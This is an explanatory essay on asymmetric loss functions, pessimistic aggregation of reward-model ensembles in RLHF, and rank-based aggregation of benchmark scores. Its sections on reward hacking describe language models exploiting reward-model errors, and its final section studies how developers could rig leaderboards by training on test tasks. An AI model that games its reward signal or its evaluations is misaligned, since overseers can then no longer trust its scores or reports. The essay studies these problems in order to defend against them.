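Suppose that overstating a system's safety score costs a company four times as much per point as understating it. These costs give the tilted absolute loss with α = 0.2, where α is the cost per point of understating divided by the sum of the two costs, or 1/(1 + 4). The best estimate is therefore the 20th percentile of the distribution over the true score, where a 20% chance of overstating at 4 units per point balances an 80% chance of understating at 1 unit per point.

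If the company's beliefs are normal with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, it should report 61.6. Its expected cost is then 14.0 units, compared with 19.9 if it reports the mean.

The company needs the 20th percentile of its beliefs about the true score, which can be far from the 20th percentile of the scores. Suppose it has 100 independent, unbiased scores with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Their mean is accurate to about 1 point, so the 20th percentile of the company's beliefs is about 69.2. The 20th percentile of the scores is about 61.6, and more testing would not raise it.

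The same percentile also applies to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a system is safe enough to release if its true score is at least 60, and releasing an unsafe system is four times as bad as holding back a safe one. The company should release the system if the probability that it is unsafe is below 20%, which means that the 20th percentile is above 60. With a 20th percentile of 61.6, the company should release it. If releasing an unsafe system were nine times as bad, the 10th percentile would have to be above 60. It is 57.2, so the company should wait.

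When a score measures something bad, the cautious estimate is above the mean. Suppose a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, with a mean of 3%. Under the precautionary loss, which divides the squared error by the estimate, the best estimate is the square root of the average squared rate, or 3.6%. *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (2020) describes this loss as a way to prevent overestimation, but the best estimate under it is never below the mean, so it guards against underestimation.

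### LINEX loss

Under the tilted absolute loss, the tenth point of error costs as much as the first. In practice, large overestimates may be disproportionately expensive. If a company slightly overstates a system's reliability, it may get a few more complaints, but if it overstates it badly, customers may stop checking the system's work. The economist Hal Varian proposed a loss for such cases in 1975. It is called LINEX, short for "linear-exponential":

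L(t, r) = exp(a(t − r)) − a(t − r) − 1

In this formula, t is the estimate, r is the true value, and a is a positive number that sets the asymmetry. The exponential term dominates for large overestimates but almost vanishes for large underestimates, where the loss grows roughly in a straight line. With a = 1, the loss for a 4-point error is 49.6 if it is an overestimate and 3.0 if it is an underestimate. *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) calculates that reducing a to 0.8 lowers the loss for the overestimate to 20.3.

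For small errors the asymmetry almost disappears. With a = 1, the loss from overestimating by 0.1 is only 7% larger than the loss from underestimating by 0.1. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) notes that LINEX loss is close to squared error when a is close to zero. A negative a penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) uses a negative a in flood forecasting to produce deliberately high predictions of a river's crest.

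To find the best estimate, we average the loss over the distribution of r:

expected loss = exp(at) × E[exp(−ar)] − a(t − E[r]) − 1

Its slope with respect to t is a × exp(at) × E[exp(−ar)] − a, which is zero when exp(at) = 1/E[exp(−ar)]. Taking logarithms and writing β for 1/a gives

t = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Arnold Zellner published this result in 1986. β has the same units as the score, and a smaller β gives a more cautious estimate.

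Economists reach the same formula from exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−x/β). For someone with this utility function, t is the certainty equivalent of an uncertain reward r, the guaranteed amount they would value as much as r. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls t the entropic risk measure. Reporting t instead of the mean is therefore consistent with maximising expected utility when the utility function is curved.

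If beliefs about r are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the LINEX estimate is μ − σ²/(2β), and the tilted loss gives the 20th percentile, μ − 0.84σ. Doubling σ therefore doubles the safety margin under the tilted loss but quadruples it under LINEX.

The LINEX estimate also depends heavily on the probability of very bad outcomes, which is hard to know. The reader who suspected a software fault in the five judges' scores gave a 10% probability to a true quality of 0. With β = 1, her LINEX estimate is 2.3. If she lowered that probability to 1% and raised the others in proportion, the estimate would be 4.5, and at 0.1% it would be 6.2. The 20th percentile is 6 in all three cases. She can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk with five scores, so most of the difference between 2.3 and 4.5 comes from her prior judgement.

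Choosing the value of *a* is also difficult. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) lists three methods people have used: asking experts, searching a grid of values for the lowest expected loss, and fixing a reasonable value in advance. It points out that a user cannot tell from these methods which value to choose for a new purpose.

Knowing how much worse overestimates are than underestimates at one error size may not be enough to choose a loss. If a user says that overestimating by one point is four times as bad as underestimating by one point, the linex parameter a must be about 2.05, which makes the ratio for two-point errors about 18. For a user who wants a ratio of four for errors of every size, the tilted absolute loss is the better choice.

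### An adversary who pays to change the rewards

The LINEX formula reappeared in 2026 in research on training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores into a pessimistic aggregate, which is lower when the scores differ more.

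Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should replace an uncertain reward. Let p be the distribution of the reward for one response. For an ensemble of five, p gives each model's reward a probability of one fifth. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but has to pay for the change. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q is from p:

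pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β × E_Q[log(Q(r)/p(r))]

E_Q is the average when r follows Q. At the adversary's best choice, r + β log(Q(r)/p(r)) must have the same value for every possible reward. Otherwise the adversary could reduce the total by moving a little probability from a reward where this quantity is high to one where it is low. Q(r) must therefore be proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β). To make the probabilities add up to 1, we divide by C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Then

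β log(Q(r)/p(r)) = −r − β log C

Adding r cancels the two r terms, so the total is −β log C for every reward. The pessimistic reward is −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], which is exactly the LINEX estimate.

The two derivations give β different meanings. In LINEX loss, the user trusts the distribution and β describes how harmful errors are, whereas in the adversary's problem β describes how wrong the distribution might be. Two developers could therefore agree on an aggregate for different reasons, one because overestimates are harmful and the other because she distrusts her reward models.

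Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument. It is above the mean whenever the reward is uncertain. The mathematics therefore does not require the pessimistic version, which they choose to prevent reward hacking.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Consider five reward models that give one response rewards of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. The mean is 1 and the minimum is −3. With β = 1, we calculate

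(4 × exp(−2) + exp(3))/5 = 4.125

and minus its logarithm is −1.42. The adversary has raised the probability of the −3 from 20% to 97%. The table shows the result for other values of β. The last column is an approximation that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

| β | Adversary's probability for −3 | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 1 | 1 |
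| 10 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 97% | −1.42 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −2.60 | −9 |
| Close to zero | 100% | −3 | no lower limit |

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary from moving it, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest reward and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the result for K reward models is never more than β log K above the minimum. With five models and β = 1, that limit is 1.61.

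The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula as a series:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)] = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, measures skew. For normally distributed rewards, every term after the variance is zero, so the approximation is exact. For other distributions, it is accurate only when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards.

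At β = 0.25 the approximation gives −9, although the lowest reward from any model was −3. Hahami and colleagues get a variance of 5 by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, one less than the number of models. Dividing by five gives a variance of 4 and a result of −7, still below every reward. With their variance, the approximation falls below the minimum whenever β is less than 0.625. They acknowledge this problem but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few models can't provide good estimates of the later terms. For five models, they estimate that even the variance has a relative error of 71%.

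The variance also does not show whether the outlier is high or low. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 have the same mean and variance as the first example, so the approximation again gives −1.5 at β = 1. The exact formula gives 0.22, compared with −1.42 in the first example. The outlier is now a high reward for a response the other models rate as mediocre, rather than a low reward that serves as a warning about a response they rate highly. Both formulas reduce the influence of the high reward, but the variance penalty pushes the result below all five of the models' rewards.

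These rules conflict with the robust ones. The median of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3 is 2, which makes sense if the low reward is probably a fault. A pessimistic aggregate moves towards the −3 because it may be a warning. If the −3 came from a crashed reward model, that one fault is enough to ruin the aggregate, and the minimum is the most fragile rule. A developer therefore needs to remove known faults before applying a pessimistic rule.

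The exact formula may not work for heavy-tailed rewards. With a Cauchy distribution, E[exp(−r/β)] is infinite, so the formula gives minus infinity for every β. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based rules in such cases, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average of a chosen share of the lowest outcomes.

The paper derives how existing rules relate to one another under stated assumptions. It contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the exact formula trains better models.

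### Coste and colleagues' experiments in 2023

The earlier rules do have experimental support. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Overoptimization occurs when further training keeps raising the predicted reward while the true quality falls. To measure true quality cheaply, they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

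1. A language model of 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each instruction, and the gold model chose the better one.
2. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these choices to imitate disagreement between human raters.
3. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, with different random seeds.
4. They optimised the language model's responses against the combined reward and measured the gold model's score.

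The researchers tried two ways of optimising. The first was best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, in which the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The second was training the language model for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The plain mean also produced gains, so much of the benefit came from having five reward models rather than from pessimism. With noisy labels, however, using the mean led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

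Under PPO, the pessimistic rules alone only reduced overoptimization, but they eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

The best evidence for how pessimism works comes from measuring disagreement among the five reward models during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model optimised their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Optimising the mean had moved the language model towards responses on which the reward models disagreed.

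Increasing the ensemble from three to four models helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little. The results also changed little across reasonable values of λ, which is convenient for developers but makes it impossible to determine a precise value from the experiments.

Hahami and colleagues propose a value of λ far outside the range that worked here. They suggest λ = 1/(2β) and, for simplicity, set β equal to the KL penalty coefficient, although they say the two need not be equal. With a coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 used in the variance measurements. With the same β, the exact formula would give a value at most 0.016 above the minimum, while the variance penalty could be much harsher than taking the minimum.

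Coste and colleagues used small models and ran most of their PPO comparisons with only one random seed. They also flipped labels at random, whereas human raters often make mistakes in the same direction. Disagreement among reward models can't reveal an error they all share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports experiments where this happened, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves it.

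### Tests since 2025

The cautious version of the mean barely helped the judge models in Wang, Zhang and Choi's 2025 experiment, which compared pairs of responses. Caution can help more when a system chooses among hundreds of responses, because the highest reward is then more likely to be an overestimate.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this with best-of-n sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To measure uncertainty without an ensemble, they trained a small network to predict a single reward model's internal features on typical responses to grade-school mathematics problems. They used the network's prediction error on each new response as the penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 512 responses per question.

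| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 71.5 | **81.1** | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | **11.9** |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | **22.1** |

The penalty improved accuracy on all three tests, but much of the improvement came from choosing typical responses, whatever their reward. As the last column shows, adding the reward to the penalty gained only 0.8 points on GSM8K and reduced accuracy on the other two tests. If the penalty worked only by correcting a useful reward for uncertainty, removing the reward should have done harm. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place.

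The experiment also shows how researchers choose a penalty's strength in practice. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 responses rose from 71.2% without a penalty to 81.0% with a penalty weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8% when the system ignored the reward. The weight of 0.8 is the one that gave the most correct answers, and nobody derived it from the relative costs of overestimates and underestimates. Coste and colleagues likewise chose λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed best. These results support using pessimism to get better responses from a flawed reward model, but they don't test whether a loss function should reflect the user's costs.

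*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to language models instead of reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Barla and colleagues split the pairs into equal parts and trained one copy of the model on each. The combined system gives a response a high probability only if every copy does. In the experiments, they approximated this rule by applying it to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

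Ordinary DPO improved for a few rounds of training and then got worse, while the combined system improved and then levelled off. At its best point, the combined system beat the original model in 76.1% of comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and 87.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other pessimistic methods. It was not compared with the average of the same copies, so these results do not show how much taking the minimum contributed. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, using more than two copies reduced performance because each copy had less data to learn from.

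A penalty for uncertainty also needs a good measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several such measures for reward models and found that the best one varied from case to case. It did not test whether any of them improved a language model in later training.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) is at most a warning that caution at one stage of training may not carry over to the next, although its result appears to count against pessimistic aggregation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained a language model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, where a more conservative model stays closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further against three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, but with only three levels a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. The further training also maximised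 the mean of the three reward models, so the experiment did not test a pessimistic aggregate.

### Whose costs?

The main objection to publishing a cautious number is that it combines evidence about a system with a judgement about what errors cost, and readers with different costs can't separate the two. The company that believed its system's safety score was around 70, give or take 10, reported 61.6. A hospital might use this report to decide whether the system should replace a more dangerous manual process. For the hospital, understating the system's safety may be four times as costly as overstating it, so its best estimate is the 80th percentile, 78.4. If it relies on 61.6, its expected cost is 39.2 units, compared with 19.9 for the mean and 14.0 for the 80th percentile.

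Readers who share the company's concerns can also misread the score. If a regulator doesn't know that 61.6 already includes a safety margin and subtracts another 8.4 points, it ends up at 53.2. That would be the right estimate only if overstating safety were about 21 times as bad as understating it.

Cautious numbers can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two systems both have a mean score of 70, but the uncertainty is 10 points for one and 2 points for the other because its developer ran more tests. Their 20th percentiles are 61.6 and 68.3. A reader could easily mistake this gap for a difference in quality, though it comes entirely from the amount of testing.

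Defenders of the decision-theoretic view reply that evaluators can publish the full distribution over the true value and let each user summarise it. Users can also work from a published interval. If they treat METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, as a lognormal distribution over the true 50% horizon, the 20th and 80th percentiles are about 4.3 and 8 hours. A buyer who would lose money by overestimating the model could plan with the lower number, while a security team worried about underestimating it could use the higher one.

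This answers the objection when evaluators have enough data to estimate a distribution. With five scores, the distribution depends heavily on the evaluator's assumptions, especially in the tails, where LINEX users need it most. Publishing it at least lets readers see and replace those assumptions. In training, a distribution isn't enough because the algorithm needs a single number for each response. But the developer who chooses that number also bears the consequences of a badly trained model, and there are usually no outside readers to mislead.

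## The case for aggregating ranks instead of scores

All the aggregates so far give a point the same value whichever scorer awards it. That may be reasonable when five judges grade one answer out of 10, but a benchmark can combine accuracy on an exam, the speed of a program and a judge's grade for an essay. People who aggregate ranks argue that such scores have no common unit, so they rank the systems on each task and combine only the rankings.

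### Scores without a common unit

Suppose system A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, and system B scores 60, 55 and 55. A has the higher mean, 63.3 compared with 56.7. If the first task used a 10-point scale instead of a 100-point one, A would score 9, 50 and 50, and B would score 6, 55 and 55. B would then have the higher mean, 38.7 compared with 36.3, although neither system has changed. The rank order on each task is the same in both versions, with B ahead of A on two of the three.

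Changing the scale of the scores doesn't change the number of wins, as long as the scores on each task stay in the same order. For example, the number of wins is the same whether running times are given in seconds, minutes or logarithms.

Reporting every score as a percentage doesn't make the scores fully comparable. A model that guesses gets about 25% on a four-option exam and about 0% on an open-ended one. If the evaluator rescales the first exam so that guessing earns 0, every gap between models on it grows by a third. Both versions are defensible, and they can put different models first when the exams are averaged. Epoch AI's index puts benchmarks on a common scale, but only by assuming the shape of the curve that relates a model's ability to its score.

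*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tasks used different metrics.

### Four rules and their losses

Suppose a benchmark ranks n models on each of its tasks. Four common rules combine the rankings:

- The mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks.
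- The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on a task, so first place earns n − 1 points and last place earns none. The overall order follows the total points.
- Pairwise majority places one model above another if it beats the other on more than half of the tasks.
- The Kemeny ranking is the overall order that contradicts the tasks least often, counting every pair of models on every task.

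When there are no ties, a model's mean win rate is its Borda total divided by n − 1 and by the number of tasks, so the two rules rank models in the same order. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark for text embeddings in many languages, ranks models by Borda count, treating each task as a voter, and also reports average scores.

Borda and Kemeny can disagree about who comes first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours, which could also be five tasks and three models. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins under Borda. But a majority of three prefers blue to each of the other colours, so Kemeny puts blue first.

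The difference comes from the loss function. We can measure how badly an overall ranking fits the five people's rankings in several ways:

| Overall ranking | Squared differences in rank | Absolute differences in rank | Pairwise disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | **10** | 10 | 5 |
| Blue, red, green | 12 | **8** | **4** |

No other order does better than these two on any of the three measures. Kemeny minimises the last column by definition. Borda always minimises the first, which we can show by letting r be a colour's rank in one person's list and x its rank in the overall order. The squared difference is r² − 2rx + x². The r² terms don't depend on the overall order, and the x² terms always have the same total because the overall ranks are 1, 2 and 3 in some arrangement. Only the total of the −2rx terms can change, and it is smallest when the colours are ordered by their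 sums of ranks, with the largest sum getting the largest x, which is the Borda order.

Someone who switches from scores to ranks still has to choose a loss. The two people who put blue last raise its average rank, just as an outlier moves a mean, while the absolute and pairwise losses give the result the majority prefers.

The Kemeny ranking is also hard to compute. Ten models have 3.6 million possible orders, and *What are the best systems?* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper uses the Borda ranking instead, which never has more than five times as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. In the colour example, the Borda ranking has 5 disagreements, compared with 4 for the Kemeny ranking.

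*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) compared Borda with a Plackett–Luce model, which treats each ranking as a noisy observation of underlying strengths. Plackett–Luce generally came closer to the reference rankings, especially when the benchmarks were varied and had missing results. Plackett–Luce was the paper's own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), an early proposal to replace mean scores with voting rules, offers several rules so that users can choose one that suits their purpose.

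### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting rules have limits that the economist Kenneth Arrow established around 1950. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies his theorem to RLHF, where the voters are people who rate a model's responses. For a benchmark, the voters are tasks. If there are at least three models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- Every possible combination of task rankings leads to an overall ranking without cycles.
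- If every task places one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task always determines the overall ranking.

Pairwise majority fails the first condition. Suppose one task ranks three models in the order X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then a majority of tasks place X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Borda, mean win rate and Kemeny fail the third condition.

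Adding other systems to the leaderboard can change which of the two systems from the first example ranks higher. When only A and B are on it, B has two wins and A has one. Two more systems are then added: C, which scores 70, 40 and 40, and D, which scores 80, 45 and 45. On the first task, both finish between A and B, so A gets 3 points and B gets none. On each of the other two tasks, B gets 3 points and A gets 2. A now leads by 7 points to 6, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed. Pairwise majority still places B above A.

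Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean of the scores, because the mean uses more than the rankings. A model's mean depends on the units of the scores but not on the other models.

Ranks also discard the size of each win. On the company's 100 office tasks, the system that saves ten minutes every time wins 60 tasks, but the other system saves more than twice as much time overall. When scores are in a unit the buyer cares about, there is little reason to replace them with ranks.

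A ranking can also turn noise into apparent differences. If twenty models score within a point of one another on a task, a rerun that changes one model's score by half a point can move it several places. HELM's newer suite, HELM Capabilities, switched from mean win rates to mean scores in 2025. Gordienko and colleagues explain that mean win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison and are sensitive to small changes in scores.

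### How the Bradley–Terry model turns votes into scores

Sometimes there are no scores to begin with. Developers who train a reward model usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

probability that a beats b = σ(r_a − r_b)

where σ is the logistic function from METR's curve. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss for one vote:

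log(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))

This is the logistic loss. It is 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 points above the loser's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's is 2 points below. If a beats b in 75 of 100 votes, the total loss is smallest when σ(r_a − r_b) = 0.75, which puts a's score log 3, or 1.10, points above b's. This is the same coin model used for passes and failures, with votes in place of test attempts. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning a vote by 2.7, so the scores have a unit.

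Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss also ranks responses exactly as Borda does if every pair has the same number of votes and each response can have any score. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for a response's score makes the wins the model predicts for that response equal its actual wins. A higher score always predicts more wins, so the response with more wins gets the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this result back through several independent discoveries.

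If the five people compare every pair of colours, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fitted model predicts that red will beat blue in 58% of votes, although red won only 40%, because red's five wins over green outweigh its loss to blue.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those a narrow majority supports. Critics object that this can reward bland answers. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. The model then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, and blue comes first. The same happens if only one person judges each pair, because every contest is then 1–0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof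 that, under this condition, RLHF does follow pairwise majorities.

Like Borda, Bradley–Terry can change its ranking of two options depending on which other options are included. Suppose someone adds navy to the colours and everyone ranks it just below blue. Blue now gets 11 points and red 9, so adding a near-copy of blue has made blue the winner. Language models often produce near-copies by giving the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it requires first choosing how to measure the similarity between two responses.

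The scores measure how often a response wins, not how much people prefer it. If everyone in one group prefers a by 1.10 points, while in another group half the people are indifferent and half prefer a by 10 points, a wins about 75% of votes in both. Bradley–Terry therefore estimates a gap of 1.10 for both groups, but the average gap in the second is 5. Halpern and colleagues explain that pairwise votes cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average value unless win probabilities rise linearly with the gap, which they don't in Bradley–Terry. Asking each person for more than one comparison can help.

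### Overruling a unanimous vote

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested Bradley–Terry against two fairness conditions from the theory of voting:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one response to another, it must get the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce it, the reward model must produce it.

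The second condition fails in the colour example, because a majority agrees with the order blue, red, green on every pair. The first condition holds as long as each response can have any score. But a real reward model must also score responses that nobody has voted on, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the features, and found that the first condition can fail too.

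A small example in the spirit of their proof needs four responses and two features:

| Response | Length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 300 | 100% |
| b | 200 | 100% |
| c | 100 | 0% |
| d | 99 | 1% |

Two of three raters value each word at 1 and each percentage point of accuracy at 2, so they rank the responses a, b, d, c. The third rater only wants short responses and ranks them d, c, b, a. If every rater votes on every pair, minimising the logistic loss gives a weight of about 0.0033 per word and 0.0021 per point of accuracy. Response d is one point more accurate than c but one word shorter, so it scores below c even though all three raters prefer it. The second condition fails too, because a majority of raters supports the order a, b, d, c on every pair and the first two raters' weights would produce that order.

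This happens because c and d are nearly identical. Scoring them in the wrong order adds only about 0.0006 to the loss per vote compared with a tie. The other five pairs differ by about 100 words or more, so they largely determine the weights.

Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the logistic loss. Any loss that isn't smallest at a tie has the problem if it is strictly convex, or if it is convex and never falls as the losing response's score rises relative to the winner's. Fitting only the majority verdicts restores the second condition, but when the score is a weighted sum, no rule that uses those verdicts alone can guarantee the first. Even the Kemeny ranking can overrule a unanimous vote if the reward model can produce only some of the possible orders.

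They propose a rule that meets both conditions. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there and picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote. It rejects any order that contradicts a unanimous vote. They present the work as a framework for comparing methods and did not test whether the rule trains better language models.

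Two later papers examine how far the problem extends. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that more flexible reward models don't remove it. Both conditions can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and unanimity can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They compare the weights to a limited budget. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score gap produces a high loss whichever response is ahead, so the weights stay small. The fit then uses them for the kinds of comparison that are most common or involve the largest differences.

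This suggests changing the data instead of the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimous votes if the comparisons all have the same length and evenly cover all directions in feature space, though majority consistency can still fail. Real datasets are unlikely to be this even, but developers can influence which responses they ask people to compare.

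Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the data unchanged and let each response's score differ slightly from the weighted sum, then look for the smallest total difference that satisfies both conditions. These adjustments don't exist for new responses, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum for every pair it orders wrongly. On a dataset of real people's preferences, this version's weighted sum had 16% fewer violations than one fitted with Bradley–Terry. Nasipuri and colleagues also point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be repaired without changing the result.

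How much a developer should worry depends on who the voters are. Hundreds of raters will seldom all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the condition matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model that prefers the less helpful, less honest and more harmful of two responses is clearly wrong. But the two responses in the example above barely differ, so preferring the wrong one does little harm by itself. The papers don't measure how often reward models make larger mistakes, or how those mistakes affect a language model in training.

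### How many tasks a developer must train on

A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark by training it on the benchmark's questions. No reasonable voting rule with three or more candidates is completely safe from manipulation, so Gordienko and colleagues measured how hard each rule is to manipulate. For every model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first.

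They used two leaderboards. HELM's results for MMLU, a broad knowledge test, cover 22 models and 57 subjects, which were treated as separate tasks. The Open LLM Leaderboard's results for BIG-Bench Hard cover 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores and all rival models' scores unchanged.

| Rule | MMLU: median count out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard: median count out of 24 | BIG-Bench Hard: models that need 5 tasks or fewer |
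|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | **44.5** | **22** | 0.49% |

To make a typical model win on BIG-Bench Hard, a developer would have to train on 92% of the tasks under the mean win rate and about half of them under the other rules. On MMLU, the shares are 78% under the mean win rate and 28% under the mean. The 95% interval for the number of MMLU tasks is 41 to 50 under the mean win rate and 13 to 22 under the mean. Many of the models on BIG-Bench Hard are closely related, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the best model from each of 718 accounts. The median number of tasks fell from 22 to 21 under the mean win rate and stayed the same under the other rules.

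Suppose the leading model scores 70% and beats 95% of its rivals on each of the 24 tasks, while the developer's model scores 40% and beats half of them. To catch up under the mean, the developer's model needs 24 × 30 = 720 more points. Training on a task adds 60 points, raising the score to 100%, so training on twelve tasks is enough. Each trained task puts the model 30 points ahead of the leader, which offsets a 30-point deficit on an untrained task. Under the mean win rate, first place on a task earns 100%, only 5 points more than the leader's 95%, while each untrained task leaves the model 45 points behind, so catching up requires training on 22 tasks.

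The median's high breakdown point protects it only against a minority of bad scores. To win under the median, a model has to reach the highest rival median on half of the tasks, and its scores on the other half can be very low. The developer therefore has to raise scores, and only to that threshold, on at most 12 of 24 tasks or 29 of 57 subjects, and on fewer if the model already reaches it on some of them. Pairwise majority has the same upper limits, because a model that comes first on half of the tasks cannot lose to any rival on more than half.

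The mean win rate's advantage is smaller for models already near the top, where cheating is most likely to matter. About 22 of the 4,507 models could reach first place under the mean win rate by cheating on five or fewer BIG-Bench Hard tasks, compared with about 44 under the mean and about 15 under pairwise majority. On MMLU, cheating on five subjects was enough for one of the 22 models under the mean win rate and three under the mean, which is too few to conclude much.

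Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under Borda and the mean win rate. They acknowledge that this offers little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for every model on both leaderboards, and a developer could train on more tasks than necessary.

The mean win rate's advantage over the mean depends heavily on the assumption that training produces a perfect score and so puts the model first on the task. Suppose training raises the developer's model only to 75%, which is still better than the leader and beats 97% of its rivals. Each task then adds 35 points instead of 60, so the mean requires 21 tasks instead of 12. The mean win rate requires 23 instead of 22, and the median still requires 12. The mean win rate's advantage over the mean therefore shrinks from 10 tasks to 2, while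 its advantage over the median remains.

Gordienko and colleagues describe their assumptions as favourable to the developer, because leaked questions may raise scores only partly and may harm performance on other tasks. Their formulas for the mean, median and mean win rate also work with smaller gains, but all the counts they report assume perfect scores. The formula for pairwise majority works only if the model comes first.

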